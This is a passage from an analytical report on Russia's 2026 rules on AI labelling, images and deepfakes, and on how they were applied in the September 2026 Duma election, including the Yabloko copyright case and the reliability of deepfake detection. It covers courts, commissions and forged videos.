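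The Duma passed the revised bill in two days, 7 and 8 July, and it became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July. It applies to "large foundation models", general-purpose AI models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) and RIA Novosti's report on the Duma vote describe how labelling is to work:

- **People who use a model** to make audio or visual material may add a warning that they used AI. They agree its format with whoever provides the model.
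- **Owners of models** must make it technically possible to build the warning into the file.
- **Owners of large sites and apps**, those with more than 500,000 users a day in Russia, must let users display the warning when they publish such material.

The companies therefore have to offer a label, but using it is optional. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's guide, summarises the change as "from an obligation to an option". A platform can still require labels in its terms of service, but that is a matter between the platform and its users. The law so far sets no penalties of its own, even for a large platform that fails to offer the label.

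The size threshold leaves another gap. Denuo notes that highly specialised AI tools fall outside the law. Programs that swap faces or redraw a speaker's mouth often use small models built for that task, and those techniques accounted for most of the deepfakes that Dialog Regions identified in 2025. As models improve, forgers may turn to larger ones that the law covers, but they would still be free to leave the label off.

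Optional labels could be useful to people who want to be open about using AI. Experts who spoke to BFM.ru (2026), a Russian business news site, thought the measure might encourage self-regulation but would not solve the problem of deepfakes or fraud. China, by contrast, has required both visible and metadata labels on AI-made content since September 2025, according to Starling's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026). EU law requires clear labels on deepfakes from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

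### New attempts to make labels compulsory

Within a month of the AI law's adoption, two groups were trying to restore the labelling duty that its drafters had removed. One was a working group of the presidential council on civil legislation, whose criticism had helped to shrink the original AI bill. The group's draft would require people who use AI models to label the images, audio and video they make, in a format set by the state. The draft did not yet specify a penalty, and experts doubted it would work against deepfakes, according to the technology news site CNews (2026).

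The other was a group of Communist deputies, Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Kornienko and Mikhail Matveev. On 17 August they introduced bill 1317978-8 to amend the new law. It would require whoever provides access to a large model to label everything people create or alter with it, in a format set by the government. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported that the deputies said they wanted to protect people from disinformation and reduce crimes committed with AI-made material.

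This bill answers Gorelkin's objection better than the one he had helped to defeat. The service would add the label as it generated the video, so a scammer who used it could not leave the label off, and nobody would need to detect the forgery afterwards. A forger could still crop out a visible mark, use a foreign service that ignored Russian law, or run a freely available model on a private computer. The bill would therefore work best against casual forgers, which might be worthwhile, since they can now make a convincing clip in minutes.

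The deputies introduced their bill only a month before the vote of 18–20 September, and neither proposal is known to have advanced before voting began.

| Measure | Who would label, or offer a label | Position during voting |
|---|---|---|
| Bill No. 1069302-8 | Platforms would label AI video | Rejected on 10 June |
| AI law, No. 243-FZ | Model owners and large platforms must offer an optional label | Labelling provisions start on 1 March 2027 |
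| Working group's draft | People who use AI models would label their material | Draft |
| Communist bill, No. 1317978-8 | Providers of large models would label their output | Before the Duma |

No general duty to label AI-made content therefore applied on the voting days. The AI law's general provisions had taken effect on 1 September, but its labelling rules start more than five months after the election. Even if those rules had been in force, a forger could lawfully have ignored the label.

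The image and voice rules in election law do not require an AI label either, at least in the Irkutsk version. The older ban on passing off false images as genuine only gave campaigns a reason to add one voluntarily.

### Deepfakes in criminal law

Criminal penalties might deter forgers who would ignore a labelling rule. Most of the proposals used one of two methods. An **aggravating circumstance**, listed in Article 63 of the Criminal Code, can apply to any crime, and the judge considers it when choosing a sentence within the range the law already allows. A **qualifying feature** belongs to a particular crime, such as fraud, and raises the range of sentences for that crime. Neither method makes creating a deepfake a crime in itself.

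In 2024 Yaroslav Nilov, an LDPR deputy, proposed a bill that would have added the use of someone's image or voice as a feature of several crimes, including fraud, extortion, theft and slander, with fines of up to 1.5 million roubles or up to seven years in prison. Nilov said that people had lost everything because criminals faked their voices, according to *Russia plans to arrest for creating deepfakes*, an article by the Belarusian opposition outlet NEXTA. NEXTA objected that Russian propagandists were the main users of the technology, citing a forged video in which a Ukrainian security official appeared to admit involvement in the Crocus City Hall attack near Moscow.

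Bill No. 1288702-8, which LDPR deputies introduced on 14 July 2026, used the first method. The party's leader, Leonid Slutsky, headed the group of sponsors, which included two senators. The aggravating circumstance would apply to crimes committed with AI-made recordings or images that show a real person saying or doing things they never said or did, or with the generated identity of an invented person. The sponsors gave fraud, slander and crimes against public safety as examples.

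Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko replied that the government's July 2024 and August 2025 comments on similar bills still applied, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. The government objected that other Russian laws did not regulate deepfakes, so adding the term to the Criminal Code risked inconsistent enforcement. The objection has some merit, since Russian law had no settled definition of a deepfake. But the bill described the material it covered in some detail, and a court could apply that description without a definition elsewhere.

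The Supreme Court objected for a different reason, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper. The court said there were few criminal cases involving AI, and it preferred to make deepfakes a feature of specific crimes such as fraud. Nilov had proposed something similar two years earlier.

The choice between the two methods matters for elections. Fraud concerns property, so a tougher fraud law would not affect someone who forged a video to influence voters. Slander is more relevant, because a forged clip of a candidate admitting to theft is a false statement that damages a real person's reputation. A generated video of an official stuffing a ballot box at an unnamed polling station would be harder to prosecute as slander, since there may be no identifiable victim. Breaches of the campaign rules are administrative offences, so an aggravating circumstance in the Criminal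 Code would not increase the fine for a deepfake in a party's advertisement.

BFM.ru's *VPNs and Neural Networks to Become an Aggravating Circumstance* (2026) reported that by late July the Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, had also drafted an aggravating circumstance for any crime committed "using information and communication technologies", including AI. Read literally, this would apply well beyond deepfakes, for example to a drug dealer who used a messaging app. Anton Tkachev, a senior member of the Duma's information policy committee and a sponsor of the May election law, supported making AI an aggravating factor because fraudsters use it so much, according to the television channel Zvezda (2026). On 12 August Vedomosti reported another bill in the Duma to toughen penalties for crimes involving AI and deepfakes.

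On 24 September, four days after the election, the interior ministry put forward a narrower version. Sergei Kalinin, a senior official in its cybercrime department, proposed treating AI as an aggravating factor in slander, the creation of malware and unauthorised access to information, Lenta.ru (2026) reported. Because it covers slander, this proposal is the most relevant to forged videos of candidates. RB.ru (2026), a business and technology site, reported that the interior and justice ministries were also drafting changes to the Code of Administrative Offences. Those changes could cover breaches of the campaign rules.

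According to Gorelkin, the ministry had already been preparing in 2024 to make AI an aggravating factor, but the idea had not become law in the two years since. The next day, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported, Senator Artem Sheikin said that courts could treat the deliberate use of AI to enlarge a crime as aggravating, but that the law would need to set exact conditions. His statement is the latest known step, and none of the proposals appears to have become law since.

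### The Supreme Court's review

The Supreme Court could change how judges handle deepfakes without new legislation. On 27 May 2026 it announced the first nationwide review of court cases involving AI, across all types of proceedings. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026) says the review covers subjects including the prosecution of deepfakes, online impersonation, and reputational damage from AI-generated content. The court plans to measure how often AI features in disputes and offences, then issue guidance that lower courts must follow. It gave no completion date.

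The review will also look at evidence, including how courts admit documents made with AI. Cases about ballot stuffing would particularly benefit from guidance on who must prove that a disputed recording is genuine and which experts may examine it.

On 19 June the court said that Russian judges were already hearing cases involving AI but that practice was still fragmentary, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. The court does not appear to have published the review's findings. Judges who heard campaign cases that summer still had to work from the June 2024 resolution, which predates the May law.

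## How the rules were applied in the summer campaign

Press reports describe two cases in which election officials used the May 2026 law between June and the vote of 18–20 September. In August a member of the regional commission in Tyumen, in western Siberia, objected to a photograph of a Lenin monument in a Communist newspaper. In September the regional commission in Pskov, in the north-west, ordered Yabloko to withdraw a cartoon. Neither case involved a deepfake. A picture from ChatGPT was part of the case in which the Supreme Court removed Yabloko's list from the Duma election in August, but the court dealt with the picture under copyright law.

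### The Lenin monument in Tyumen

The Communist Party's Tyumen branch had printed 20,000 copies of a newspaper for the Duma election and the concurrent regional parliament election. A section called "Good Deeds" described a Lenin monument erected in the town of Tobolsk in 2024. According to Argumenty Nedeli (2026), a Russian weekly, the party's leader, Gennady Zyuganov, had paid for the statue and Communist deputies had paid to landscape the square around it. The town later received the statue as a gift. The item included a photograph of the monument.

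Nikolai Shadrin, a member of the regional election commission, objected to the photograph. Tamara Kazantseva, who leads the party's regional branch, said that the Communists had cited Article 1276 of the Civil Code, which lets people freely reproduce works of art that stand in public places. This defence was weak because the article protects a photographer against a copyright claim over the statue but does not cover whether a campaign may show the person the statue portrays.

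Shadrin then sent the newspaper to Moscow, where the CEC advised that the party could not distribute it. Kazantseva said the branch did not argue because it knew it would lose in court, and the party's Central Committee also advised her not to waste time on a lawsuit. The branch printed another 20,000 copies with a picture of Kazantseva in place of the monument, and the commission did not object. The new print run cost 52,000 roubles (about $610), roughly 20 times the maximum fine a private individual faced for unlawful campaign material in 2023. The Communists promised to hand out the original copies after the election.

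It is unclear whether the regional commission took a formal decision. Kommersant reported that the commission had rejected the print run, but the commission said it had not officially received any newspapers showing the monument. It confirmed that publishing them would have broken the law. According to Meduza, it added that campaign material could not lawfully show dead people in any form, "whether a monument or a painting". Most likely, one member objected, the CEC supported him, and the party gave way before the full commission had anything to vote on.

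An informal objection of this kind spares a party a penalty but leaves it little to challenge in court. No judge considered whether a photograph of a public monument counts as an image of a dead person under the law. The Communists would probably have lost, as they expected, because the Supreme Court's 2024 guidance already listed both dead people and works of art, but a judgment would have made it clearer to other parties what the ban covers.

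Kommersant wrote that this was apparently the first case in which the ban had worked in practice. The political analyst Konstantin Kalachev described the outcome as formally correct but "in essence a mockery". He said that, read this way, the ban could cover almost any monument to a historical figure, including the Red Square statue of Minin and Pozharsky, who led a volunteer army in the 17th century. He also objected that it cut today's parties off from their ideological predecessors.

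Kalachev's first point affects every party. If "in any form" is taken literally, a candidate could break the law by posing on Red Square with that statue in the background. Candidates of all parties also lay flowers at war memorials, many of which show soldiers. Officials are unlikely to pursue every such picture, so the rule's effect depends largely on whose material they examine closely. The Tyumen reading matters more than one regional official's opinion because the CEC was involved, and other commissions that asked it the same question would probably have received the same answer.

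### Yabloko's cartoon in Pskov

In the second case, the Pskov commission warned Yabloko's local branch about a 15-second campaign video. The Pskov Information Agency (2026), a regional news service, obtained the written warning. From the third to the sixth second, the video showed stylised people standing on green grass and holding placards. The placards carried slogans, including "For peace and freedom!" and "For life without fear", and the name of the party's Pskov branch.

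The commission accepted that the figures were minimalist cartoons and not photographs of particular citizens or candidates, but decided that they were still images of fictional people. It wrote that the graphics could have been made with digital tools or AI and therefore fell under the ban on fictional people created with information technology. None of the exceptions applied, since the figures were not candidates and could not give written consent.

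The commission did not establish that AI had made the cartoon. Under its reading of the rules, it did not need to, because almost every modern animator uses a computer.

The decision also gives one answer to the question of how realistic a figure must be to count as a human being. The Pskov figures were much simpler than the people on the Communists' 2025 Chelyabinsk leaflet, who were detailed enough for the appeal judges to call them attractive. If a minimalist cartoon counts, a party can hardly illustrate a crowd of supporters without photographs of real people. No court is known to have tested this reading, and another commission could take a narrower view.

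The cartoon seems unlikely to have deceived anyone. Viewers would not have mistaken the figures for real supporters, and it used nobody's face or voice without permission. A drawing of people with placards is also weak evidence of popularity, though Yabloko's opponents might suspect the party of trying to suggest support it lacked. The commission said it objected to the figures, not the slogans, but "For peace and freedom!" was a politically sensitive message from the only party campaigning for an immediate truce with Ukraine.

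The commission ordered the branch to immediately stop distributing the video in both the Duma and regional assembly elections. Yabloko also had to take steps to remove or block it across the internet. If the party continued, the commission could ask the police, a court or Roskomnadzor to act. The warning came after the Supreme Court had removed the party's federal list, but Yabloko still had candidates in single-member districts.

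Ten days later, on 12 September, the same commission ruled against one of those candidates, Evgeny Vasilyev, who was standing in the Pskov district. It declared printed material by him unlawful and voted to refer the matter to law enforcement. The commission's press service warned that distributing such material leads to administrative liability but did not say which rule Vasilyev had broken, so this case cannot be counted as a third use of the May law. The material might, for example, have lacked required details about its printer or funding.

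By 17 September Yabloko had also lost its party list in the regional assembly election, according to the local news site Pskovskaya Lenta Novostei. The cartoon is not known to have contributed to this.

### No known fine or deepfake case

Neither the Tyumen case nor the Pskov cartoon led to a reported fine, and no court is known to have ruled on the new image and voice rules before the vote. Officials also did not report using the rules against a forged video of a real person. Pamfilova said during the voting that various kinds of deepfakes were spreading, but nobody is known to have faced a case under the May law for making one.

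The absence of such cases does not prove that the law had no effect on deepfakes. It may have discouraged parties from making them, and a party that decides against an AI video leaves no record of the decision. On 24 August the business daily Vedomosti ran an article on why parties would not use neural networks widely in their campaigning. Officials had so far applied the rule to a statue and a cartoon, however, so an anonymous forger had little reason to worry about it.

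The two reported cases are also probably an undercount. The Tyumen newspaper became public knowledge even though the commission had no official copy of it. If a candidate quietly changed a poster after a phone call from an official, the national press would probably not report it.

### The ChatGPT picture and the case against Yabloko

Russian courts can also apply a much harsher rule, which for almost 20 years has let them cancel the registration of candidates and party lists whose campaigning breaks intellectual property law. Kommersant's *Lawyers Study the Practice of the "Killer Norm"* (2026) describes an analysis of 327 court decisions under this rule. Photographs and other images were the most common subject, at up to 38.7% of disputes. Emblems and trademarks came second. Disputes over items such as maps, fonts and software grew from isolated cases in 2012–2016 to about a fifth of the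 total in the latest five-year period.

A competitor can search a rival's posters and videos for a photograph or tune used without permission, then ask a court to remove the rival from the election, even if the competitor does not own the copyright. Rodina, one of the smaller parties on the Duma ballot, did this to Yabloko. Alexei Zhuravlev, the deputy who explained Rodina's lawsuit to the press, had also co-sponsored the rejected bill on labelling AI video.

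On 10 August the Supreme Court granted Rodina's claim and cancelled the registration of Yabloko's federal list. The court did not make its ruling public at first. Two days later several media outlets and Yabloko itself summarised it, and Meduza's *Russia's Supreme Court disqualified the only antiwar party over copyright, campaign financing* (2026) sets out which of Rodina's claims succeeded. The copyright claims made up most of the lawsuit:

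| Material | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Picture from ChatGPT | Infringement |
| Lines "Let there always be sunshine" and "If only there were no war" | Infringement |
| Poll results from the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation | Infringement |
| Photograph of Hiroshima after the atomic bombing | Free to use, more than 80 years after publication |
| Party logo, said to copy a 1920 poster by El Lissitzky | Claim rejected |
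| Drawings of a peace dove | No breach, because Yabloko had a contract with the artist |

The picture was a ChatGPT collage that Yabloko used to frame an interview with Grigory Yavlinsky, one of the party's founders. NeMoskva's *A logo from the Reds, an image from ChatGPT* reports Rodina's argument that using the collage infringed the copyright of OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. The court agreed that Yabloko should have obtained the rights holder's consent. Yavlinsky also quoted the two disputed lines in that interview, so a large part of the copyright case came from one piece of campaign material.

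The finding on ChatGPT is open to serious objections. OpenAI's terms of use have long given users whatever rights the company holds in the images they generate. Russian law defines the author of a work as the person whose creative labour produced it, and an AI model is not a person. Yabloko could therefore argue that it needed nobody's permission. Rodina could reply that OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so a Russian party may not be able to rely on the company's terms. OpenAI did not bring the case. The published summaries do not explain how the judge resolved the issue.

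None of this depended on the May 2026 law, because the issue was whether Yabloko had permission to use a picture. It did not matter whether the picture showed a dead, invented or consenting person, and an AI-generated landscape with nobody in it could raise the same copyright problem. Labelling the collage as AI-made would not have helped, because the court objected to the lack of permission, not to any deception of voters.

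By the court's reasoning, a competitor could sue any party that cannot document its rights to an AI-made picture. A contract was enough to defeat the claim over the dove, so a party might protect itself by paying for an AI service whose written terms clearly allow use in an election. No court is known to have accepted this defence for an AI image. Kommersant expects the Yabloko decision to start a new line of disputes over AI-generated pictures and over the use of neural networks themselves.

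### The other grounds for removing Yabloko

The ChatGPT picture was one of several reasons for the ruling, and the court might well have reached the same decision without it. Vesti, a state news outlet, reports that Rodina's main complaint was about violations connected with Yabloko's funding.

As part of the funding case, Rodina said that thousands of social media posts supporting Yabloko had appeared after the CEC registered the party's list. Some were on networks that Russia blocks, and some came from people and projects that the state has designated foreign agents. Rodina alleged that Yabloko had paid for the posts from outside its official campaign fund. Meduza reports that the lawsuit offered no evidence of payment. Yabloko's lawyers said that the party had neither ordered the posts nor paid for them.

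The court nevertheless sided with Rodina. It reasoned that Yabloko could not have used its campaign fund to pay for posts on blocked networks. If so, any payment would have been unlawful, but this does not show that Yabloko made one. According to the party, the court did not address its argument that users and media outlets had published the posts on their own initiative. If supporters' unpaid posts can count against a party, it cannot reliably comply, because it cannot control what other people write about it.

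The other part concerned donors. The CEC presented a report by Rosfinmonitoring, the state agency that tracks suspicious payments, which identified 74 people among Yabloko's donors and business contacts who had received 80 million roubles from 310 foreign entities between 2023 and 2026. Yabloko answered that money from abroad does not make every later donation foreign, because a donor might have sold foreign shares and then given from Russian income. It said that only 16,900 roubles of its donations had failed to meet the legal requirements and that it had returned this money. The court found no evidence of the refunds in the case file.

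The 80 million roubles is the amount the 74 people received from abroad over several years, not the amount they gave to Yabloko. Some of the 74 were business contacts rather than donors. Records of individual donations would be needed to show how much foreign money, if any, reached the campaign.

Rodina had also accused Yabloko of extremism, citing the party's opposition to the crackdown on LGBTQ people and arguing that peace with Ukraine would stop Russia from taking the rest of the Donbas. The Supreme Court did not rule on these claims because the judge said they belonged in separate proceedings. The ruling removed the only party on the ballot whose programme called for a ceasefire, but it did not decide whether a party may lawfully include that policy.

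### Yabloko's appeals

Yabloko appealed, and the Supreme Court's appeal panel rejected the complaint on 17 August. Govorit Moskva (2026), a Moscow radio station, reported that the ruling took effect at once. The CEC had told the panel that it saw no grounds to overturn the removal, and the Prosecutor General's Office also supported the removal. By the next day the commission had taken Yabloko off the ballot, where it had been placed second by lot. The party's candidates in single-member districts could still stand, since the ruling covered only the federal list.

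On 2 September Yabloko filed a 64-page complaint asking the Supreme Court's presidium to review the case. About a day later the court refused to pass it on, according to Pskovskaya Lenta Novostei. Yabloko's press service said it did not yet know the reasons and that the party's lawyers had begun preparing a complaint to the Constitutional Court. The election went ahead without the party's list.

### Copyright claims against other candidates

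The Greens, like Rodina, used copyright that summer. On 28 July the St Petersburg City Court cancelled the registration of Yuri Kulikov, a New People candidate for the city's legislative assembly. Mikhail Amosov, his rival from the Greens, had complained that a campaign video used a piece of music without naming its author, RIA Novosti reported.

Samara's regional court disqualified Mikhail Matveev, a sitting Communist deputy and a sponsor of the August bill on labelling AI output. Anna Sarantseva, a Party of Pensioners candidate in the same district, had sued him, saying he used photographs, including some of himself, without the copyright holders' permission. She also objected to his use of Microsoft fonts, because the company had restricted their licensing for Russian users after the full-scale war in Ukraine began. Samara's election commission supported her claim, according to Meduza's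 *A Russian court disqualifies a sitting Communist deputy*. Matveev appealed, and on 26 August a court in Nizhny Novgorod reversed the decision.

His success shows that a technical copyright claim did not always end a candidacy, even when an election commission supported it. But a candidate who wins on appeal still spends part of a short campaign in court.

### Whom the rules affected

Both known uses of the May law were against opposition parties, the Communists and Yabloko. This is consistent with REM's argument that the law favours United Russia, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Ten parties had lists in the Duma election, and 39 regions were choosing regional parliaments at the same time, so commissions must have received a great deal of campaign material. To show that the commissions treated parties unequally, a researcher would need to find similar pictures that they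 had allowed in United Russia's material, or compare how often they objected to each party's submissions. The reports of the two cases contain no such comparison.

The parties also differed in what they wanted to print. A ban on pictures of the dead will affect a party that campaigns on Lenin more often than one that relies on serving ministers, even if officials apply it evenly. This could explain the Tyumen case but not the Pskov cartoon, since any party might use drawings of ordinary people. The cartoon is therefore the better test of even treatment. If commissions elsewhere let other parties use similar cartoons, Yabloko would have a strong complaint.

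There were slightly more copyright cases, but they are not a representative sample, because the press is more likely to report the removal of a well-known candidate than a failed claim. Plaintiffs from Rodina, the Party of Pensioners and the Greens brought cases against Yabloko, a Communist candidate and a New People candidate, but none against United Russia. The small parties may have been attacking their closest rivals for votes, but that explanation is less convincing for Rodina, a nationalist party that shares few voters with the anti-war Yabloko.

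## Deepfakes during the September 2026 vote

On 19 September, the second day of voting, Ella Pamfilova said that deepfakes about the election were circulating and that their number would grow. Press reports of her briefings describe only two AI-made videos: a comic clip she showed as a warning and a joke video election officials had made about a colleague. The next day she listed false or disputed videos spreading online, including old footage with a new caption and a recording she called forged. The reports do not say that AI made any of these.

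### What officials expected

In November 2025 Natalya Budarina, the election commission's secretary, forecast more deepfakes. In May 2026 Alexander Kharichev of the presidential administration said that AI would become an important part of election campaigns. Senator Vladimir Dzhabarov was more concerned with the voting itself. He warned about hostile actors recruiting AI specialists, www1.ru reported, and the Federation Council warned more broadly that AI could be used to make provocative material while people were voting.

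Kharichev's forecast was about campaigning, which the May 2026 law regulates, while Dzhabarov's was about sabotage, which the law mostly does not regulate. In the subheading of its August article on parties' limited use of neural networks, Vedomosti called the technology a tool for fighting opponents.

On 17 September, the day before voting began, Parlamentskaya Gazeta wrote that Russia's opponents would try new methods, mainly deepfakes of violations at polling stations. Pamfilova had warned about the same kind of forgery in July 2025. If the forecast was right, most of the dangerous videos would show precinct officials and ballot boxes, not candidates.

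### Could someone alter a live broadcast?

In her report on preparations for the vote on 17 September, Pamfilova warned that AI could now change the picture from a polling station while it was being broadcast. After an "unauthorised intrusion", she said, viewers would see a person doing "something completely different" from what that person was really doing. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, she said that live substitution took the problem of AI-altered video to a new level.

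The attack she described has two parts, and the attacker would need to succeed at both.

Video from a polling station camera goes to a recorder or computer on site, then over a network to a central system and on to viewers. To change what everyone sees, an attacker has to control one of those points and replace the real video with an altered version. A DDoS attack can take a broadcast offline but does not give the attacker control of its contents.

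**The attacker needs a model that can keep up with the broadcast.** At 25 frames a second, a new picture arrives every 40 milliseconds. The attacker could delay the broadcast by several seconds to give the software more time for each frame, but it would still have to finish 25 frames for every second of video or fall further behind. The false action also has to fit everything that follows. If a fake official pushes a thick stack of ballots into a transparent box, the stack has to stay there for the rest of the day, even when real voters walk in front of it.

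Live deepfakes of faces are already practical. In slides for the interagency working group on deepfakes in May 2026, Deshkina of VisionLabs described fraudsters who called a bank by video to confirm a false identity, and a bank employee who didn't notice the deepfake and approved the transactions. Those fraudsters supplied the video themselves, so they didn't have to break into anyone's system, and they only had to change a face that filled much of the screen. Changing what a whole person does in a wide shot of a busy room is much harder.

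A much easier option for a forger who wanted to discredit the election was to take a recording from a polling station, alter it over several hours and post it as a leaked broadcast. This would require no intrusion, and people who saw the clip on a messaging channel would have no quick way to tell that it differed from the original stream.

An insider who controls a stream could also use the same technology, or replay footage from a quiet hour, to hide real ballot stuffing. Pamfilova's warning, as reported, mentioned only intruders. Protecting against both would require either an independent copy of the video held by someone outside the election commission, or cameras that digitally sign each segment so that any later change is detectable.

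It is unclear from the reports which of these protections, if any, the commission used. Lenta.ru reported only that polling stations in every region would have video surveillance, not how many stations would have it. At least some party representatives could see the video, because Communists in the Mari El republic, on the Volga, used the surveillance system to report ballot stuffing on the last day of voting.

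Access had been narrower in some places at earlier elections. The regional news site semnasem.cc reported that in September 2024 the commission, citing public safety, recommended limiting access to the broadcasts in Crimea, Sevastopol and six regions near Ukraine, and allowing only accredited journalists to take photographs at polling stations there. It made an exception for two Duma by-elections in the Bryansk and Rostov regions, where everyone taking part in the electoral process could use the cameras. Limits like these make a forged clip harder to refute because fewer people can compare it with the original or with their own recordings.

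No report from the three days of voting describes an altered live broadcast. According to Vesti, Pamfilova said on 19 September that a powerful cyberattack on Moscow's online voting platform was continuing and that the authorities were repelling it, but that platform is a separate target from the polling-station cameras.

### Two demonstrations on 19 September

On the morning of 19 September, Pamfilova called the danger of AI-generated deepfakes "very high", RT reported. That afternoon, RIA Novosti published a one-sentence news flash in which she said that various deepfakes were spreading and would increase. The flash included no example, number or source.

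The examples Pamfilova gave that day were demonstrations. In the clip with Kanye West at a polling station, the other voters included an alien and a pensioner with a hippopotamus. The news site Nakanune.ru also spotted the Joker from the Batman films. Pamfilova called the clip "pure virtual rubbish" but said that producing such videos was a real threat. According to Vesti, she added that human reason was digging itself a very deep pit and that she hoped humanity would come to its senses in time.

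Neither outlet names the maker of the clip, who is very unlikely to have expected viewers to believe that a hippopotamus had come to vote. The clip is therefore evidence of what the software can do, but it provides little information about attempts to deceive voters.

The St Petersburg election commission made the second video, a joke deepfake of its own chair, whom Life.ru names as Maxim Meiksin. The commission wanted to show how far manipulation with AI could go. The image rule did not apply because the video was not campaign material.

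Demonstrations have some value as public education, and this one suggests that making a deepfake of an election official takes no special expertise. But they can also mislead, as Vesti's report on the joke shows. Right after describing it, the report quotes Pamfilova's statement that the commission was already recording various deepfakes. A reader could easily take the joke as an example of the threat, although an election commission made it.

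### The videos that were in circulation

Pamfilova was more specific on 20 September, the last day of voting. She told a briefing that "the whole internet is littered with all kinds of fakes, conjecture and hysterics." Prime, a news agency in the same state media group as RIA Novosti, gives three examples and adds that in some cases people had reused old recordings.

#### The observer in Kamchatka

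The best documented case began on the first day of voting in Yelizovo, a town in Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. Posts on social media claimed that polling station 104 had not let an observer in on time, and a video appeared to show a guard blocking the way. Lenta.ru, which prepared its article with the fact-checking brand Lapsha Media, traced the claim to an anonymous channel called Future Movement. The channel later deleted its post, but a local Communist activist, Ilya Bykov, had already picked up the story. It then spread widely in messaging apps, though the news media did not repeat it.

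The video was real but was filmed elsewhere, at polling station 723 in Ivanteevka, near Moscow, in 2024. The guard it showed had refused to admit an observer, who got in later.

Kamchatka's public headquarters for election observation had checked the claim with the observers at station 104, who said they had entered without difficulty and watched officials seal the ballot box. The headquarters also pointed out that the room in the video looked different from the one at the station's official address. Finally, it said that the law allows nobody inside a polling station when commission members are absent, and that the video showed only a guard. This argument is weaker, because someone could have broken the law. The match with the 2024 footage is much better evidence, because it explains where the video came from.

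The check was fairly quick, but when Lenta.ru published its article at 11:37 Moscow time on 18 September, it was already 20:37 in Kamchatka, after polling stations usually close. Voters there had two more days to vote, so the correction still came in time to matter.

This is also the only one of the three cases in which journalists traced how the story spread. They traced it to an anonymous channel and a Russian party activist. Their findings don't support Dzhabarov's expectation that AI specialists would be recruited, although anyone could be behind the anonymous channel.

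#### Armed men in Donetsk

Another recording came from the Russian-controlled part of Ukraine's Donetsk region. People who shared it said it showed residents voting at gunpoint. Pamfilova replied that the soldiers were there to protect civilians from Ukrainian drone attacks.

In her answer, she accepts that armed soldiers were present where people voted, so the dispute is about what the footage means, and calling it fake obscures that. The soldiers may have had orders to guard against drones, and a resident handed a ballot in front of them may still have felt unable to refuse. Software for detecting forgeries could not settle the matter, which would require interviewing the voters somewhere they could speak safely.

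#### The ballot boxes in Novaya Usman

The third video seemed to show unsealed ballot boxes at polling station 2301 in Novaya Usman, a village in the Voronezh region. Pamfilova said that the station used different boxes and that the video was forged, judging by "a number of signs". RIA Novosti reported the same conclusion.

Of her three examples, this is the closest to a deepfake. Somebody may have used AI to generate the video or alter a real one, or may have filmed other boxes in another room and added a false caption. The reports do not describe the signs, identify who examined the video or mention an independent check. A still from the station's own camera, showing the real boxes at the same time of day, would have let others judge. In 2024 the commission had recommended a ban on photography in the Voronezh region and others. If similar limits applied in 2026, ordinary observers would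 have had few pictures of their own as proof.

#### Forged documents

Some of the forgeries were written documents. On 17 September Lenta.ru reported that decrees forcing men to vote at military enlistment offices were forged, and the next day Vesti listed a story about a fake appeal of this kind. With the country at war, such a document could frighten men away from voting. Vedomosti reported that the CEC had warned of fake letters demanding a halt to election preparations. AI could have written these texts, but a person could also have made them with a word processor and a copy of an official letterhead.

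#### Were there really deepfakes?

Some deepfakes probably circulated during the vote, since Dialog Regions had found hundreds in late 2025, when there was no national election. Pamfilova may have chosen not to describe the more convincing ones because a national briefing would have given them a larger audience.

Her public examples nevertheless do not suggest that AI forgeries were a major part of the problem. She had been asking for legislation for more than a year, so she had good reason to present a strong example if she had one. The false claim about Kamchatka required only an old video and a new caption. The commission had warned about live alteration of a broadcast, the most advanced technique available, but people who wanted to spread doubt could do so with simple methods.

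### How reliable are the detection tools?

Besides Dialog Regions' Zefir, Russian deepfake detectors include one that VisionLabs sells to banks, telecommunications companies and others, though Deshkina's slides do not list the CEC as a customer.

The VisionLabs system is a neural network trained on the output of the main deepfake generators. It checks a picture or video for traces left by these generators and gives a score, which it converts into a verdict. A newer component predicts the type of deepfake and which network produced it. The system can run during a live call or check a file afterwards. It has to be updated regularly because new generators leave different traces.

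VisionLabs reports accuracy of 96% to 99.7% for its installations at banks and communications services. Those figures are good, but for three reasons they are a limited guide to accuracy in an election.

The detector looks for fake faces, but polling-station cameras usually cover a whole room, where faces are small, and a forger might change only a pair of hands and some paper. In one installation, the system checks one to three frames, which can be enough for a customer facing a bank's camera but may miss an action that takes several seconds.

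There are also likely to be far more genuine recordings than deepfakes. If people posted 1,000 genuine clips from polling stations and forgers posted 20 deepfakes, a detector that was right 96% of the time about both would catch 19 of the deepfakes but also flag 40 genuine clips. About two-thirds of the clips it flagged would therefore be genuine. With 99.7% accuracy, it would catch all 20 deepfakes and wrongly flag about three genuine clips. VisionLabs lets customers adjust the balance between missed fakes and false alarms. A false alarm is more serious for an election commission, which may be ignoring a crime if it rejects an honest observer's video, than for a bank, which can ask an honest customer for another document.

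Finally, a deepfake detector does not check captions. The Kamchatka video was an authentic recording, and a perfect detector would have passed it. Deshkina's slides separate deepfakes from "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools and little or no AI. A real clip with a false date is simpler still. Different methods work for each kind of material:

| Material | Example from September | What could expose it |
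|---|---|---|
| Old video with a false caption | Guard in "Kamchatka" | A search for the original |
| Real video with a disputed meaning | Soldiers in Donetsk | Witnesses and longer footage |
| Staged, edited or generated video | Possibly the boxes in Novaya Usman | The station's own recording; a detector, if AI was used |
| Altered live broadcast | None reported | An independent copy of the stream; people in the room |

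RIA Novosti reported a record number of observers, more than 380,000, including over 1,000 foreigners. The observers' value as witnesses depends on their independence, which EPDE had questioned for some of them.

People are poor at spotting deepfakes unaided. The slides cite a survey from the end of 2024 by MWS AI, a technology company, and the consultancy B1, in which more than 1,600 people looked at pictures of faces. On average, 73% took a deepfake for a real person, and each of the six genuine photographs looked like a deepfake to at least 17% of respondents. Generators have improved since then, so people would probably miss more deepfakes today.

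### Real footage and the claim that it is fake

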